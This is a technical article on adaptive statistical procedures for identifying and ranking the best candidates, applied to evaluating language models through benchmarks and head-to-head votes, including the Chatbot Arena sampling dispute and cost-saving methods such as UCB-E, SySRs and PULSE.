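For means of 2, 1 and 0 with equal noise, the targets are in the ratio 1.03 : 1 : 0.25, which gives shares of 45%, 44% and 11%. OCBA's formula is an approximation that works best when the leader gets far more measurements than each rival. Here it gives the bottom candidate 11% instead of the optimal 7%, but these shares require only about 5% more measurements than the optimal ones.

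### Procedures for fixed confidence

A fixed-confidence procedure also needs a rule for when to stop. *LUCB* (lower and upper confidence bounds), which Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues introduced in 2012, concentrates on the two candidates that matter most at each moment:

1. Measure every candidate once, and put a margin of error around each average.
2. Find the leader, which is the candidate with the highest average.
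3. Find its strongest rival, which is the other candidate whose average plus margin is highest.
4. Measure both once and update their margins.
5. Stop and name the leader when its average minus its margin is above the rival's average plus its margin. Otherwise return to step 2.

LUCB never eliminates a candidate for good. A weak candidate stops being the strongest rival once its margin is narrow enough, but it can become the strongest rival again if the others do worse than expected.

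Once the leader is stable, LUCB gives it half of the measurements. This is close to the optimum for means of 2, 1 and 0, but too much when there are many equally strong rivals. In the example with ten candidates and nine tied rivals, the leader should get 25%, but LUCB gives it 50% and uniform evaluation gives it 10%. By the formula above, both allocations need 25% more measurements than the optimal one. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the proved guarantee for LUCB is much looser, allowing up to 292 times the gap sum for each unit of log(1/δ). The 292 comes from the method of proof and is a poor guide to how many measurements LUCB uses in practice.

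Garivier and Kaufmann designed *track-and-stop* to reach the optimal shares exactly in the long run:

1. Measure every candidate once.
2. Compute the optimal shares as if the current averages were the true means.
3. If any candidate has fewer than about √t of the t measurements so far, measure the one with the fewest. Otherwise, measure the candidate furthest below its computed share.
4. For the leader and each rival, compute [n₁nₐ/(n₁ + nₐ)] × (difference between their averages)²/2σ², where n₁ and nₐ are their numbers of measurements. With right-or-wrong questions, a similar formula applies.
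5. Stop and name the leader when all these values exceed a threshold. Otherwise return to step 2.

The quantity in step 4 is the lower bound's measure of evidence, calculated with estimated means instead of the true ones. The sampling and stopping rules therefore both follow from the same formula.

The √t rule protects against early results that underrate the best candidate, whose computed share of measurements could then be too small for the procedure to correct the error. Garivier and Kaufmann found that the measurements forced by this rule rarely make a difference but are sometimes necessary. For example, if second and third place are tied, the procedure could run forever with positive probability without them.

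They proved that as δ approaches zero, the average number of measurements approaches the lower bound, whatever the means are. At everyday error rates, the threshold in step 5 requires many more measurements than the lower bound. For right-or-wrong questions, the threshold they proved safe is log(2t(K−1)/δ). With 8 models, 2,400 measurements and δ = 5%, it equals 13.4, about five times the 2.65 in the lower bound. In their simulations they used a lower threshold, log((log t + 1)/δ), which would be 5.2 here. They had not proved it safe, but found that it was still stricter than necessary.

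### Tracking the shares for a ranking

Track-and-stop needs only two changes to produce a full ranking. In step 2, the evaluator computes the optimal shares for ranking, and in step 4, the evidence must exceed the threshold for every pair of neighbours in the current order. Wu and colleagues' procedure, CAET (Cost-Aware Pairwise Exploration Task), adapts these two steps to any goal on their list and uses a slightly higher threshold, log(2tK(K−1)/δ). They proved that its total cost approaches the lower bound as δ approaches zero, or comes within any chosen factor above 1 of that bound, depending on the type of noise.

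CAET also covers candidates that cost nothing to measure, such as patients in a trial who receive no treatment. The lower bound doesn't limit free measurements, so the procedure gives these candidates a share of the measurements that approaches 100% as δ shrinks. Knowing their means very precisely reduces the number of measurements needed that do have a cost. Wu and colleagues tested CAET on rankings of three candidates, setting the cost of measuring each candidate to its gap to the leader, so measuring the leader was free. The total cost came close to the lower bound for small δ.

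CAET's main practical drawback is computation, because it has to solve an optimisation problem after every measurement. Wu and colleagues suggest measuring in batches as a possible remedy. Uniform evaluation is therefore the simpler choice when candidates are roughly evenly spaced, but an adaptive procedure is worth the extra computation when a few are nearly tied, as with the models at 61 and 60.

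### How close a fixed budget can come to the optimum

With a fixed budget of T measurements, the error probability of a good procedure falls roughly like exp(−rT), and the aim is to make the rate r as large as possible. The usual benchmark is the *static oracle*, an imaginary evaluator who knows all the means and fixes the best shares in advance. For bell-shaped noise of equal size, the oracle's rate is the maximum evidence per measurement from the lower bound. For means of 2, 1 and 0, the oracle uses the same shares of 47%, 46% and 7%, for a rate of 0.1167.

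In 2022 Chao Qin asked whether the theory of track-and-stop has a fixed-budget counterpart, with one procedure that achieves the best possible rate for every set of means. Such a procedure exists for two candidates with equal bell-shaped noise, because sampling both equally is always optimal. In 2023 Rémy Degenne proved that none exists for two candidates with right-or-wrong answers. He also proved this for bell-shaped noise, but only when there are at least e^(80/3) candidates, or about 380 billion.

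Goldberger closed this gap in July 2026 by proving that no such procedure exists for three or more candidates. The result covers many common types of noise, including bell-shaped noise of known size and right-or-wrong answers. For every procedure that finds the best candidate in the long run, there is at least one set of means where its rate is at most

1/(1 + s₃ + s₄ + … + s_K), with sⱼ = 1/(1 + √(j−1))²,

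times the oracle's. With three candidates, this is 85%, so on that set of means the procedure needs at least 17% more measurements than the oracle for the same very small error probability. With ten candidates, it is 55%, which means at least 80% more measurements. The shortfall grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

The proof starts from a baseline set of means and changes it in K−1 ways. One change reverses the top two candidates, and each of the others moves one of the lower candidates into first place. Suppose one of the changed sets is true, but the data happen to look like the baseline. The procedure can correct the error only if it keeps measuring the candidates whose scores have changed. Because the data don't identify those candidates, it has to spread its measurements over all of them. The oracle is given the means, so it can concentrate on the candidates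 that matter in that one case. Goldberger's examples use gaps of very different sizes, and the bound does not imply a shortfall this large for an ordinary set of candidates.

Procedures such as OCBA estimate the oracle's shares and try to match them. In *Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection*, a draft of December 2026, Li and Wan consider procedures that find the best candidate in the long run and whose shares approach the oracle's for every set of candidates of a given type. They prove that in many settings the error probability of any such procedure does not fall exponentially, let alone at the oracle's rate. The table shows where an exponential fall is possible.

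| Noise | Two candidates | Three or more, no ties | Three or more, with a tie below the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped, known size | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bell-shaped, unknown size | No | No | No |
| Right-or-wrong answers | No | No | No |

The cause is again a bad start. If the best model gets almost all of its early questions wrong, its estimated accuracy is close to zero. A model that always fails has almost no noise, so the optimal share calculated for it is also close to zero, and the procedure collects very little data that could correct the mistake. With bell-shaped noise of unknown size, an inferior candidate can cause the same problem by producing a few high scores that are almost identical. It then looks like a clear winner with hardly any noise, so the procedure rarely measures it again. The probability of such a start does not shrink exponentially with the budget, because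 it depends on a vanishing fraction of the measurements. A fixed-confidence procedure could recover by running longer.

As a remedy, Li and Wan propose evaluating uniformly for a fixed fraction of the budget, then following the estimated optimal shares for the remaining fraction f. They prove that this restores the exponential fall. With three or more candidates and bell-shaped noise, it also gives a higher rate than uniform evaluation alone if f is small enough. For means of 1, 0 and 0 with σ = 1, uniform evaluation has a rate of 1/12, and the remedy with a small f raises it to (1 + f/2)/12. How small f must be depends on the unknown means, so an evaluator cannot use the theorem to choose f.

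In simulations, a half-and-half split worked well. Li and Wan used means of 1, 0 and −0.5 and noise with a variance of 0.5, which the procedures had to estimate. With 2,400 measurements, three tracking procedures that started with uniform evaluation had rates of about 0.21, compared with 0.17 for uniform evaluation alone and 0.22 for the oracle. At these rates, the three procedures need about 20% fewer measurements than uniform evaluation to reach the same error probability. When they followed the estimated shares almost from the start, their rates dropped close to zero.

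These rates describe extremely rare errors. In this simulation, uniform evaluation has an error probability below one in a billion after only 150 measurements. An evaluator who would accept a 5% risk of error is working in a very different range, and Li and Wan stress that their results don't contradict the good performance of OCBA and similar procedures with ordinary budgets. Still, an initial round of uniform evaluation protects against misleading early results with little extra measurement, and the elimination procedures already include one. With 8 models, sequential halving uses a third of the budget on its first, uniform round, so every model gets at least 1/24 of the measurements, however poor its early results.

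Since no procedure can match the oracle for every set of means, Goldberger suggests comparing procedures with each other by checking whether one has at least as high a rate as another for every set of means. For two candidates with right-or-wrong answers, Wang and colleagues proved in 2024 that no procedure does at least as well as uniform evaluation for every set of means and better for some. For three or more candidates with equal bell-shaped noise, Imbens and colleagues constructed an elimination procedure in 2025 that improves on uniform evaluation in this sense.

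## What changes when models are compared head to head?

The allocations in the previous section assume that each measurement gives a score for one candidate. In many evaluations of language models, a person instead sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is often easier than giving consistent scores. The result is a table of how often each model beat each of the others, and the evaluator has to decide what "best" and "ranking" mean for that table.

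### From win probabilities to an order

Each pair of models has a win probability, the chance that the first beats the second in one comparison. With 50 models, there are 1,225 unknown win probabilities, one for each pair, instead of 50 unknown mean scores. Evaluators usually simplify the problem by assuming the probabilities follow a pattern.

The most common assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each model a single strength ξ and sets the probability that A beats B to

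1/(1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)).

A lead of 0.4 in strength means winning 60% of the time, and a lead of 0.8 means 69%. So if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C 69% of the time.

*Strong stochastic transitivity* is a weaker assumption. If A is better than B and B is better than C, it requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. In this example, A could beat C from 60% to 100% of the time. The *stochastic triangle inequality* adds an upper limit. A's margin over 50% against C can't exceed the sum of the other two margins, so A could beat C at most 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions.

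Two definitions of "best" don't require such a pattern. One is the *Condorcet winner*, a model that beats every other model more than half the time. The other is the model with the highest *Borda score*, its probability of beating a randomly chosen opponent, which Heckel and colleagues' algorithm estimates. The best model can differ between the two definitions, but it is the same under strong stochastic transitivity, because a better model then does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent.

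### A best model without a ranking

In this invented example, each row shows how often a model beats the model in each column.

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| **B** | 45% | – | 90% | 40% | 58% |
| **C** | 45% | 10% | – | 60% | 38% |
| **D** | 45% | 60% | 40% | – | 48% |

Suppose that, of four models, A usually beats each of the others, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Among the other three, B usually beats C, C usually beats D, and D usually beats B. Any ranking of these three places at least one model below another that it usually beats, and more data can't change that. Finding the best model is therefore a well-defined goal here, but ranking all four by who beats whom is not. Some sets of models have no Condorcet winner, such as three models arranged in a circle where each always beats the next.

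Borda scores always produce an order, apart from ties. Here the order is B, A, D, C. B comes first because it beats C heavily, even though it usually loses to A. B's lead depends on which opponents are included. Without C, B's score falls to 42.5% and it drops from first to last. A would still be the Condorcet winner no matter which rivals were removed.

Leaderboards that use Bradley–Terry scores also follow the Borda order if every pair of models counts equally. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that when people's preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the scores are the best fit to those preferences under that equal weighting. The best fit matches each model's predicted total of wins to its actual total, so models with higher Borda scores get higher Bradley–Terry scores. For the table above, the best fit puts B first and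 predicts that B beats A about 53% of the time, although A wins 55% of their comparisons.

The choice of pairs can also change the leader. If an evaluator fits the model to raw votes, and the pair A–B has more than twice as many votes as any other pair, A comes first instead of B. To prevent this, an evaluator can weight each vote in inverse proportion to the probability of choosing that pair. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes this correction for the leaderboard of the same name, where the public votes on answers from two anonymous models.

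### When every comparison is equally reliable

The simplest theory of noisy comparisons assumes that a true order exists and that there are no near ties. In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) assumed that every comparison is right with at least some fixed probability above one half, such as 2/3, even between neighbours in the order. They proved that finding the best of n candidates with error probability δ takes on the order of n log(1/δ) comparisons, while sorting them all takes on the order of n log(n/δ). No algorithm can improve on either number by more than a constant factor.

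A simple way to find the best candidate is to hold a knockout tournament and repeat every match about log(n/δ) times, but this takes as many comparisons as sorting, up to a constant factor. Feige and colleagues reduce the number by making matches longer in later rounds. A match has one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third, and so on. With 1,024 candidates, the final has 19 games, but the whole tournament has 3,049, or about three per candidate, because most matches take place in the early rounds. The best candidate plays only ten matches, and its risk of losing shrinks quickly from one round to the next. Multiplying the length of every match by a factor proportional to log(1/δ) brings its total risk of losing below δ.

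Sorting doesn't allow this saving. If the better candidate always wins with probability 2/3, two neighbours in the ranking have the same chance of beating any other candidate, so only direct comparisons can show which of them is better. As in any exact ranking, the evaluator has to divide the allowed error probability among all the neighbouring pairs, so each pair takes about log(n/δ) comparisons.

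Feige and colleagues' sorting algorithm reaches this limit by inserting candidates one at a time into a sorted list. To place each one, it repeatedly halves the range of possible positions. At each step, it checks that the candidate belongs in the current range and goes back a step if the check fails. It can therefore undo early mistakes, and about log(n/δ) steps are enough to place a candidate reliably.

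For a fixed δ, noise of this kind increases the number of comparisons by only a constant factor for both goals. Finding the best candidate still takes a number proportional to n, and sorting them all takes a number proportional to n log n. Finding the median candidate takes a number proportional to n without noise, but with noise it takes as many as sorting, up to a constant factor. Naming the top k takes on the order of n log(k/δ) comparisons for k up to half the field. With 1,000 candidates and δ = 5%, the logarithm is 3.0 for the best candidate, 5.3 for the top ten and 9.9 for the full order.

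These results depend on choosing opponents well. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that methods based on Borda scores can be very inefficient here. Suppose there are 100 models and the better model in any pair wins two thirds of the time. Neighbours' Borda scores then differ by only a third of a percentage point, because both have the same chance of beating every other model. At a 5% error rate, separating the top two takes about 106,000 comparisons per model against random opponents, but only about two dozen direct comparisons. This doesn't contradict Heckel and colleagues' lower bound, which applies to algorithms that must find the Borda order even when the win probabilities follow no pattern.

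### When some pairs are much closer than others

In practice, a model may beat one rival 90% of the time and another only 51%. Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues, in *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions* (2017), avoid the problem of near ties by accepting approximate answers. A model counts as approximately best if no other model beats it with probability above 1/2 + ε, and a ranking counts as approximately right if no model beats a higher-ranked one with probability above that same threshold.

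Assuming only strong stochastic transitivity, they found an algorithm that names an approximately best model after on the order of (n/ε²) log(1/δ) comparisons. Its main component works like this:

1. Choose a model at random as the champion.
2. Compare it with a challenger (2/ε²) log(2n/δ) times.
3. If the challenger wins more than 1/2 + ε/2 of these comparisons, make it the champion. Otherwise, drop it.
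4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no challengers remain.

With 100 models, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, each challenger takes about 1,660 comparisons, for a total of about 164,000. If the procedure drops the best model, the champion was within ε of it, apart from an error probability that δ covers. Strong stochastic transitivity then guarantees that no other model beats the champion by more than ε either. The full algorithm first uses a strong model from a random sample to eliminate most of the other models, which removes the log n in step 2 from the total.

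A full ranking can require a number of comparisons proportional to n², even if ε is as large as 1/4. Falahatgar and colleagues prove this with an example in which the top model always beats the bottom one, but every other pair is almost exactly even. With 100 models, only one of the 4,950 pairs matters, and the other results don't show which one it is. An algorithm that makes at most n²/20 comparisons has less than a 50% chance of trying that pair. If it misses the pair, it can only guess which of the two models should be higher, so its success rate stays below 75%.

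Finding an approximately best model is easy in the same example, because any model except the bottom one will do. The example also violates the stochastic triangle inequality. If that inequality held, every model in between would have a clear margin against the top model, the bottom model or both, so there would be many useful pairs for the algorithm to find. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017) showed that when both assumptions hold, an approximate ranking takes close to n log n comparisons for fixed ε. Approximate ranking by Borda score also takes on the order of n log n comparisons, but it requires no assumptions, because a single lopsided pair hardly affects a model's average.

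Real chatbots are unlikely to resemble this example, so the n² result is a poor guide to how many votes an arena needs. But it does show how much work an evaluator saves by assuming the Bradley–Terry model, which satisfies the triangle inequality.

For exact answers, the number of comparisons again depends on sums of inverse squares, with a pair's margin over 50% taking the place of the gap. For a full ranking, Ren and colleagues found an algorithm that matches their lower bound up to a constant under strong stochastic transitivity, if the margins are not too unequal or δ is small enough. They also proved that knowing the Bradley–Terry model holds lowers the bound by at most a constant factor. For finding the best model, their 2020 work adds the triangle inequality as an assumption and shows that the number of comparisons is at most on the order of the sum of

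(1/margin²) × (log(1/δ) + log log(1/margin))

over all the models except the leader, using each one's margin against the leader.

Suppose four models have Bradley–Terry strengths of 0.84, 0.44, 0.04 and 0. The leader beats the others 60%, 69% and 70% of the time, so the sum of 1/margin² for finding the best model is about 156. The third model beats the fourth only 51% of the time, which raises the sum for the full ranking to about 20,200. A near tie low in the order still takes most of the comparisons, even though assumptions about win probabilities can make ranking easier.

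### How Chatbot Arena chose its pairs

Chatbot Arena started in April 2023 and had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models by January 2024. That is roughly 200 votes per pair if all the pairs had equal shares. Chiang and colleagues' sampling rule chose each pair with probability proportional to

√(V/m) − √(V/(m + 1)),

where m is the number of votes on that pair so far and V is the estimated variance for the pair. This is the amount by which one more vote would shrink the standard error of the pair's estimated win probability. If two pairs have the same variance but one has 100 votes and the other 400, the rule picks the first about eight times as often.

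The rule is suited to estimating the whole leaderboard, since a pair near the bottom gets as many votes as an equally uncertain pair at the top. But it isn't designed to find the exact ranking, because it doesn't prioritize comparisons between models next to each other in the order.

Chiang and colleagues also don't have to separate near ties in the published ranking. They give each model a rank of one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. If the intervals have a joint confidence level of, say, 95%, there is at least a 95% chance that no model is ranked worse than its true rank. The true leader is therefore among the models in first place with at least that probability, although there may be many of them.

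### The dispute over unequal sampling

The platform did not keep to this rule, according to Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They examined two million comparisons covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. On some days, a model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, ten times the highest rate for developers such as the Allen Institute for AI. They estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had submitted its own models to the leaderboard and began asking about sampling after one seemed to appear too rarely.

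Arena, as the platform is now called, replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. It disputed a claim that open-source models received only 8.8% of the data, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, since Singh and colleagues' estimates for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

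Showing strong models more often is a reasonable way to find the best one. Reweighting can stop this from biasing the scores, but it can't make up for missing data. Other things being equal, a model with a tenth as many comparisons has a standard error about three times as large, so its place in the ranking is less certain. Unequal sampling also gives some developers more data to train on. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show that the model would gain as much with human voters.

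Retiring models causes a different problem, because reweighting works only if every pair keeps some chance of selection. A retired model is never compared with newer ones, so its position relative to them depends entirely on shared opponents and on the Bradley–Terry model being a good fit. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had disappeared from new comparisons without notice, while the official list of retired models had 47.

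Singh and colleagues also criticised private testing, in which a developer tries several unreleased versions and publishes only the best. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. The developer is using the arena to find its own best candidate, but the winner's score tends to be too high because it won partly by luck. If 27 equally good versions each have a standard error of 10 points on their scores, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Arena estimated the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new votes arrive. This is correct, since the new votes played no part in choosing the version, but the score at launch can still be inflated.

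Singh and colleagues recommended returning to the 2024 rule, but the current policy is simpler. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, says that public models typically have equal chances of selection, though Arena makes adjustments such as showing new or leading models more often. At least 20% of comparisons must be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the leaderboard. If some of its votes predate its release, its score remains preliminary until it receives enough new ones. Arena now also publishes a list of all retired models.

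Giving every model an equal chance of being compared helps rank them all, while extra comparisons for leading models help find the best one. Arena doesn't publish the size of these adjustments in its policy, so it is unclear how much they favor the leading models.

### Choosing pairs for every rating or only for the winner

Newer methods choose pairs with a more explicit goal. *Fewer Battles, More Gain* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to rate all the models accurately. It uses Fisher information, which measures how much a result is expected to reveal about the models' unknown strengths. In the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison that one side wins with probability p provides p(1 − p) units of information about the difference in strength. An even match provides 0.25 units and a match that one side wins 90% of the time provides 0.09, so close matches are more informative.

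The value of comparing two models also depends on what the evaluator already knows about each. Liu and colleagues offer two criteria that account for this. *A-optimality* minimises the total variance of the estimated strengths, and *D-optimality* maximises the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which shrinks the joint uncertainty about all the strengths. Neither criterion gives extra weight to the leading model. On simulated and real data, their method used comparisons more efficiently than existing approaches and gave more reliable results.

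Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best Arm Identification via Dueling Feedback*, look only for the Condorcet winner, the model that beats every other model head to head, and try to find it at the lowest total price. Each model has a known price per answer, and a comparison costs the sum of the two prices. They assume that a Condorcet winner exists, which they checked on real data. Under this assumption, the evaluator can identify the winner by showing that every other model loses to at least one opponent, without showing that the winner beats each of them. For each losing model, the evaluator can choose the opponent that makes the loss cheapest to show.

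Assuming that a Condorcet winner exists can save many comparisons. In the earlier table with models A to D, A beats each rival only 55% of the time, which takes many comparisons to establish. But D beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats D 60% of the time. Since B, C and D each lose to another model, only A can be the winner. If all comparisons cost the same, Gharat and colleagues' lower bound for δ = 5% is about 164 comparisons, none of them involving A. Showing directly that A beats each rival would take about 964 by the same calculation. However, if A actually lost to B, there would be no Condorcet winner, and an evaluator who assumed there was one and relied on those three defeats alone would still name A.

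The algorithm adapts track-and-stop to pairs of models and accounts for each model's price. Its total cost approaches the lower bound as δ approaches zero. In simulations with three models, where the best model's price ranged from 1 to 19 times that of the others, the algorithm always cost less than a version that ignored prices. As the best model became more expensive, the algorithm chose cheaper pairs more often.

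It also spent less on Chatbot Arena data for text, image generation, vision and search. These tests used δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a far stricter error rate than most evaluators need, so the savings could differ at a 5% error rate. Replacing the stopping rule with one based on confidence intervals reduced the cost further, which suggests that measurement often continued after the winner was clear under the original rule.

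## How much testing does a search for the best language model save?

Many benchmarks have a fixed list of questions and score each answer directly, without head-to-head votes. Evaluating models on such a benchmark means filling in a table with one row per model and one column per question. Each cell requires calling the model and grading its answer. A model's score is the average of its row. Exhaustive evaluation fills in every cell, while an adaptive search tries to find the row with the highest average by filling in only a small share of them.

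Full tables can be expensive. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, estimated that running 153 models on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval would cost almost $800, including grading by GPT-4 Turbo. Agents cost far more to evaluate because they take many steps per task. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, cite costs of up to $2,829 for one run of the assistant benchmark GAIA and about $40,000 for a comparison of 9 models on 9 agent benchmarks.

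### Dropping weak models early

Zhou and colleagues started from UCB-E, a fixed-budget procedure that Audibert and colleagues had introduced in 2010. It works like this:

1. For each model, add a bonus of √(a/n) to its average score, where n is the number of questions it has answered and a is a constant.
2. Take the model with the highest total and ask it a random question that it hasn't answered yet.
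3. Repeat until the budget runs out, then name the model with the highest average.

With a = 1, a leader that averages 80% after 400 answers has a total of 0.85. If another model averages 60%, its total falls below 0.85 after about 16 answers, and the procedure does not test it again unless the leader's total drops.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on six tables with 103 to 205 rows and 784 to 1,546 columns. The rows were different models, the same models with different settings, or one model with different prompts. They ran each procedure 50 times and counted how often it named the best row or one practically as good, for instance within 0.1 points. For comparison, they used three methods that spread the calls evenly.

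On AlpacaEval, UCB-E found the best model in all 50 runs after filling in 8% of the cells, while methods that spread tests evenly needed 80–90%. This was the harder of two versions of the table because it left out GPT-4 Turbo, the clear winner, which had also graded the answers. Across the six tables, the share of cells needed for a perfect record ranged from just under 5% to more than 20%. A perfect record in 50 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

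The hardest tables compared prompts for a single model, because the prompts' scores lie close together. The gap sum for finding the best, which leaves out the leader's own term, was 107,445 for 205 prompts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For AlpacaEval, it was 966 with GPT-4 Turbo included and 4,462 with it excluded.

An evaluator can't use the theory of UCB-E to choose a budget for tables like these. With m models, T calls and a gap sum of H, the theorem gives an upper bound on the error probability of 2Tm × exp(−(T − m)/(18H)). For all six tables, this bound exceeds 1 even if T is large enough to cover every cell.

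### Asking every model the same questions

UCB-E draws questions separately for each model, so one model may look better only because it got easier questions. An evaluator can avoid this by *pairing*, which means giving the models the same questions and comparing their answers to each one.

Suppose model A would answer 80% of a large benchmark correctly and model B 78%, and they disagree on 10% of the questions:

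| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 74% | 6% |
| **A wrong** | 4% | 16% |

On each shared question, the difference between A's and B's scores is +1 with probability 6%, −1 with probability 4%, and otherwise 0. Its mean is 0.02 and its variance is 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996. If each model gets its own random questions, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two scores' variances, 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.3316. The number of questions needed is proportional to the variance, so using shared questions reduces it by a factor of 3.3. At a 5% error rate, the formula for separating two candidates gives 674 shared questions, or 2,244 separate questions for each model.

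The saving depends on how often the models disagree. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the general rule that pairing subtracts twice the covariance of the two models' scores from the variance of the difference. If A and B succeeded and failed independently, they would disagree on 33% of the questions and pairing would save nothing. If A correctly answered every question that B did, they would disagree on 2%, and 133 shared questions would be enough.

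The same questions are usually hard for different language models. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance. In the paper's more cautious example, pairing removes a third of the variance.

Lyu, Nejma and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs*, combined pairing with elimination. Their procedure, Synchronized Successive Rejects (SySRs), modifies successive rejects, which drops the weakest candidate after each phase. Successive rejects remains competitive with newer methods, according to *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (2026). SySRs gives all the remaining models the same questions. It has no settings to tune, and its guarantee improves as the models become more similar.

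In the earlier example of successive rejects with 8 models and 2,400 calls, each finalist answered 540 questions. If the finalists are A and B, the worse one scores higher about 21% of the time when they answer different questions and 7% when they answer the same ones.

Across 15 standard benchmarks, SySRs had a lower average error rate than every method Lyu and colleagues compared it with. It also needed the smallest budget to find the best model reliably when each method was tested on its own hardest benchmark. According to the summary accompanying *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* at the ICML conference, the possible saving is a factor of three.

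Pairing alone is a poor substitute for elimination when most candidates are weak. One of the even methods tested by Zhou and colleagues gave all the models the same questions but was still far less efficient than UCB-E on AlpacaEval. Pairing also helps with a full ranking, though, because it makes the comparison between any two neighbours more precise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extended the paired analysis to any number of models and applied it to six open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering 14 subject areas. Claims that one model ranked above another held up only after the analysis accounted for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons.

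### Predicting the empty cells

If the same questions are hard for different models, an evaluator can also predict many of the scores. Zhou and colleagues' second procedure, UCB-E-LRF, does this by *low-rank factorisation*. In its simplest form, the predicted score is the product of one number for the model and one for the question. If real scores followed this pattern exactly, 988 of them would determine all 160,720 scores in the table of 205 prompts and 784 questions.

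Real scores don't, so the procedure also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It fits the factorisation 64 times, leaving out different random parts of the data, and measures how much the predictions vary. After filling in a random 5% of the table, it repeatedly picks the most promising model and tests it on the questions whose predictions are most uncertain.

On the hard tables of prompts, UCB-E-LRF reached high precision with about 10% less of the table than UCB-E. On easy tables such as AlpacaEval, UCB-E needed 2–3% less of the table than UCB-E-LRF. The gain depended on choosing the uncertain questions. When Zhou and colleagues kept the predictions but drew questions at random, the procedure did significantly worse on the GSM8K prompts.

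Predictions can also help an evaluator score every model. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) used the Rasch model, which gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty. The difference between the two determines the probability of a right answer, as in the Bradley–Terry model, with the question as the opponent. The researchers fitted the Rasch model to 183 language models and over 78,000 questions from 22 datasets. When they compared a right answer with a wrong one, both left out of the fitting, the Rasch model had given the right one a higher probability of being correct 83% of the time on average. Once the difficulties are known, an evaluator can compare language models that answered different questions, wherever they stand in the ranking.

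### Correcting wrong predictions

A factorisation can systematically overrate one model, which may lead to the wrong model being chosen as the best. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model has answered 100 of them, 80 correctly. It would get 720 of the other 900 right, so its mean score is 80%. If the factorisation predicts 765 right answers among those 900, the estimated score is 84.5%. This 4.5-point error is larger than many gaps between leading models.

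Tolochinsky and colleagues designed a procedure called PULSE to remove this bias. It builds on UCB-E but changes how the evaluator estimates each model's score:

1. Add the model's known scores to the predicted scores for its remaining questions.
2. Draw a random batch of those remaining questions, ask the model, and compare its real scores with the predictions.
3. Scale the average error in the batch up to all the remaining questions and correct the total by that amount.
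4. Average the corrected estimates from all the batches so far.

In the example, the predictions are 5 points too high. If the error in the batch is also 5 points, PULSE subtracts 5% of 900, or 45 right answers, and gets 80%. One batch may over- or underestimate the error, but the correction is right on average because the batch is random. Statisticians call such an estimate *doubly robust* because it is unbiased if either the predictions are good or the sampling probabilities are known.

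Bad predictions can still make the estimate noisier, so PULSE multiplies all predictions by a weight between 0 and 1, which it chooses from earlier data. The best possible weight removes a fraction ρ² of each correction's variance, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and real scores. A correlation of 0.7 removes about half of it, and a correlation of 0.3 removes 9%.

Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on stored results for about 4,400 models. One table covered 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions, and another covered 9,500 questions from five other benchmarks. They used the older half of the models to learn about the questions, then searched for the best model in the newer half. In some tests, they selected 1,000 models so that the top two were about 1, 2 or 3 points apart.

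PULSE needed up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E to name the best model correctly in 95% of runs. The largest budget, 540,800 calls, would fill only about 2% of the MMLU-Pro table for the newer models. A version that treated the predictions as real scores did worst on both tables at every budget. UCB-E-LRF doesn't correct its predictions either, but it beat UCB-E on Zhou and colleagues' hardest tables, so uncorrected predictions can help or harm depending on the data. PULSE's correction makes predictions much safer to use, but its gains in these tests also relied on results from some 2,200 older models, and a new benchmark has no such results.

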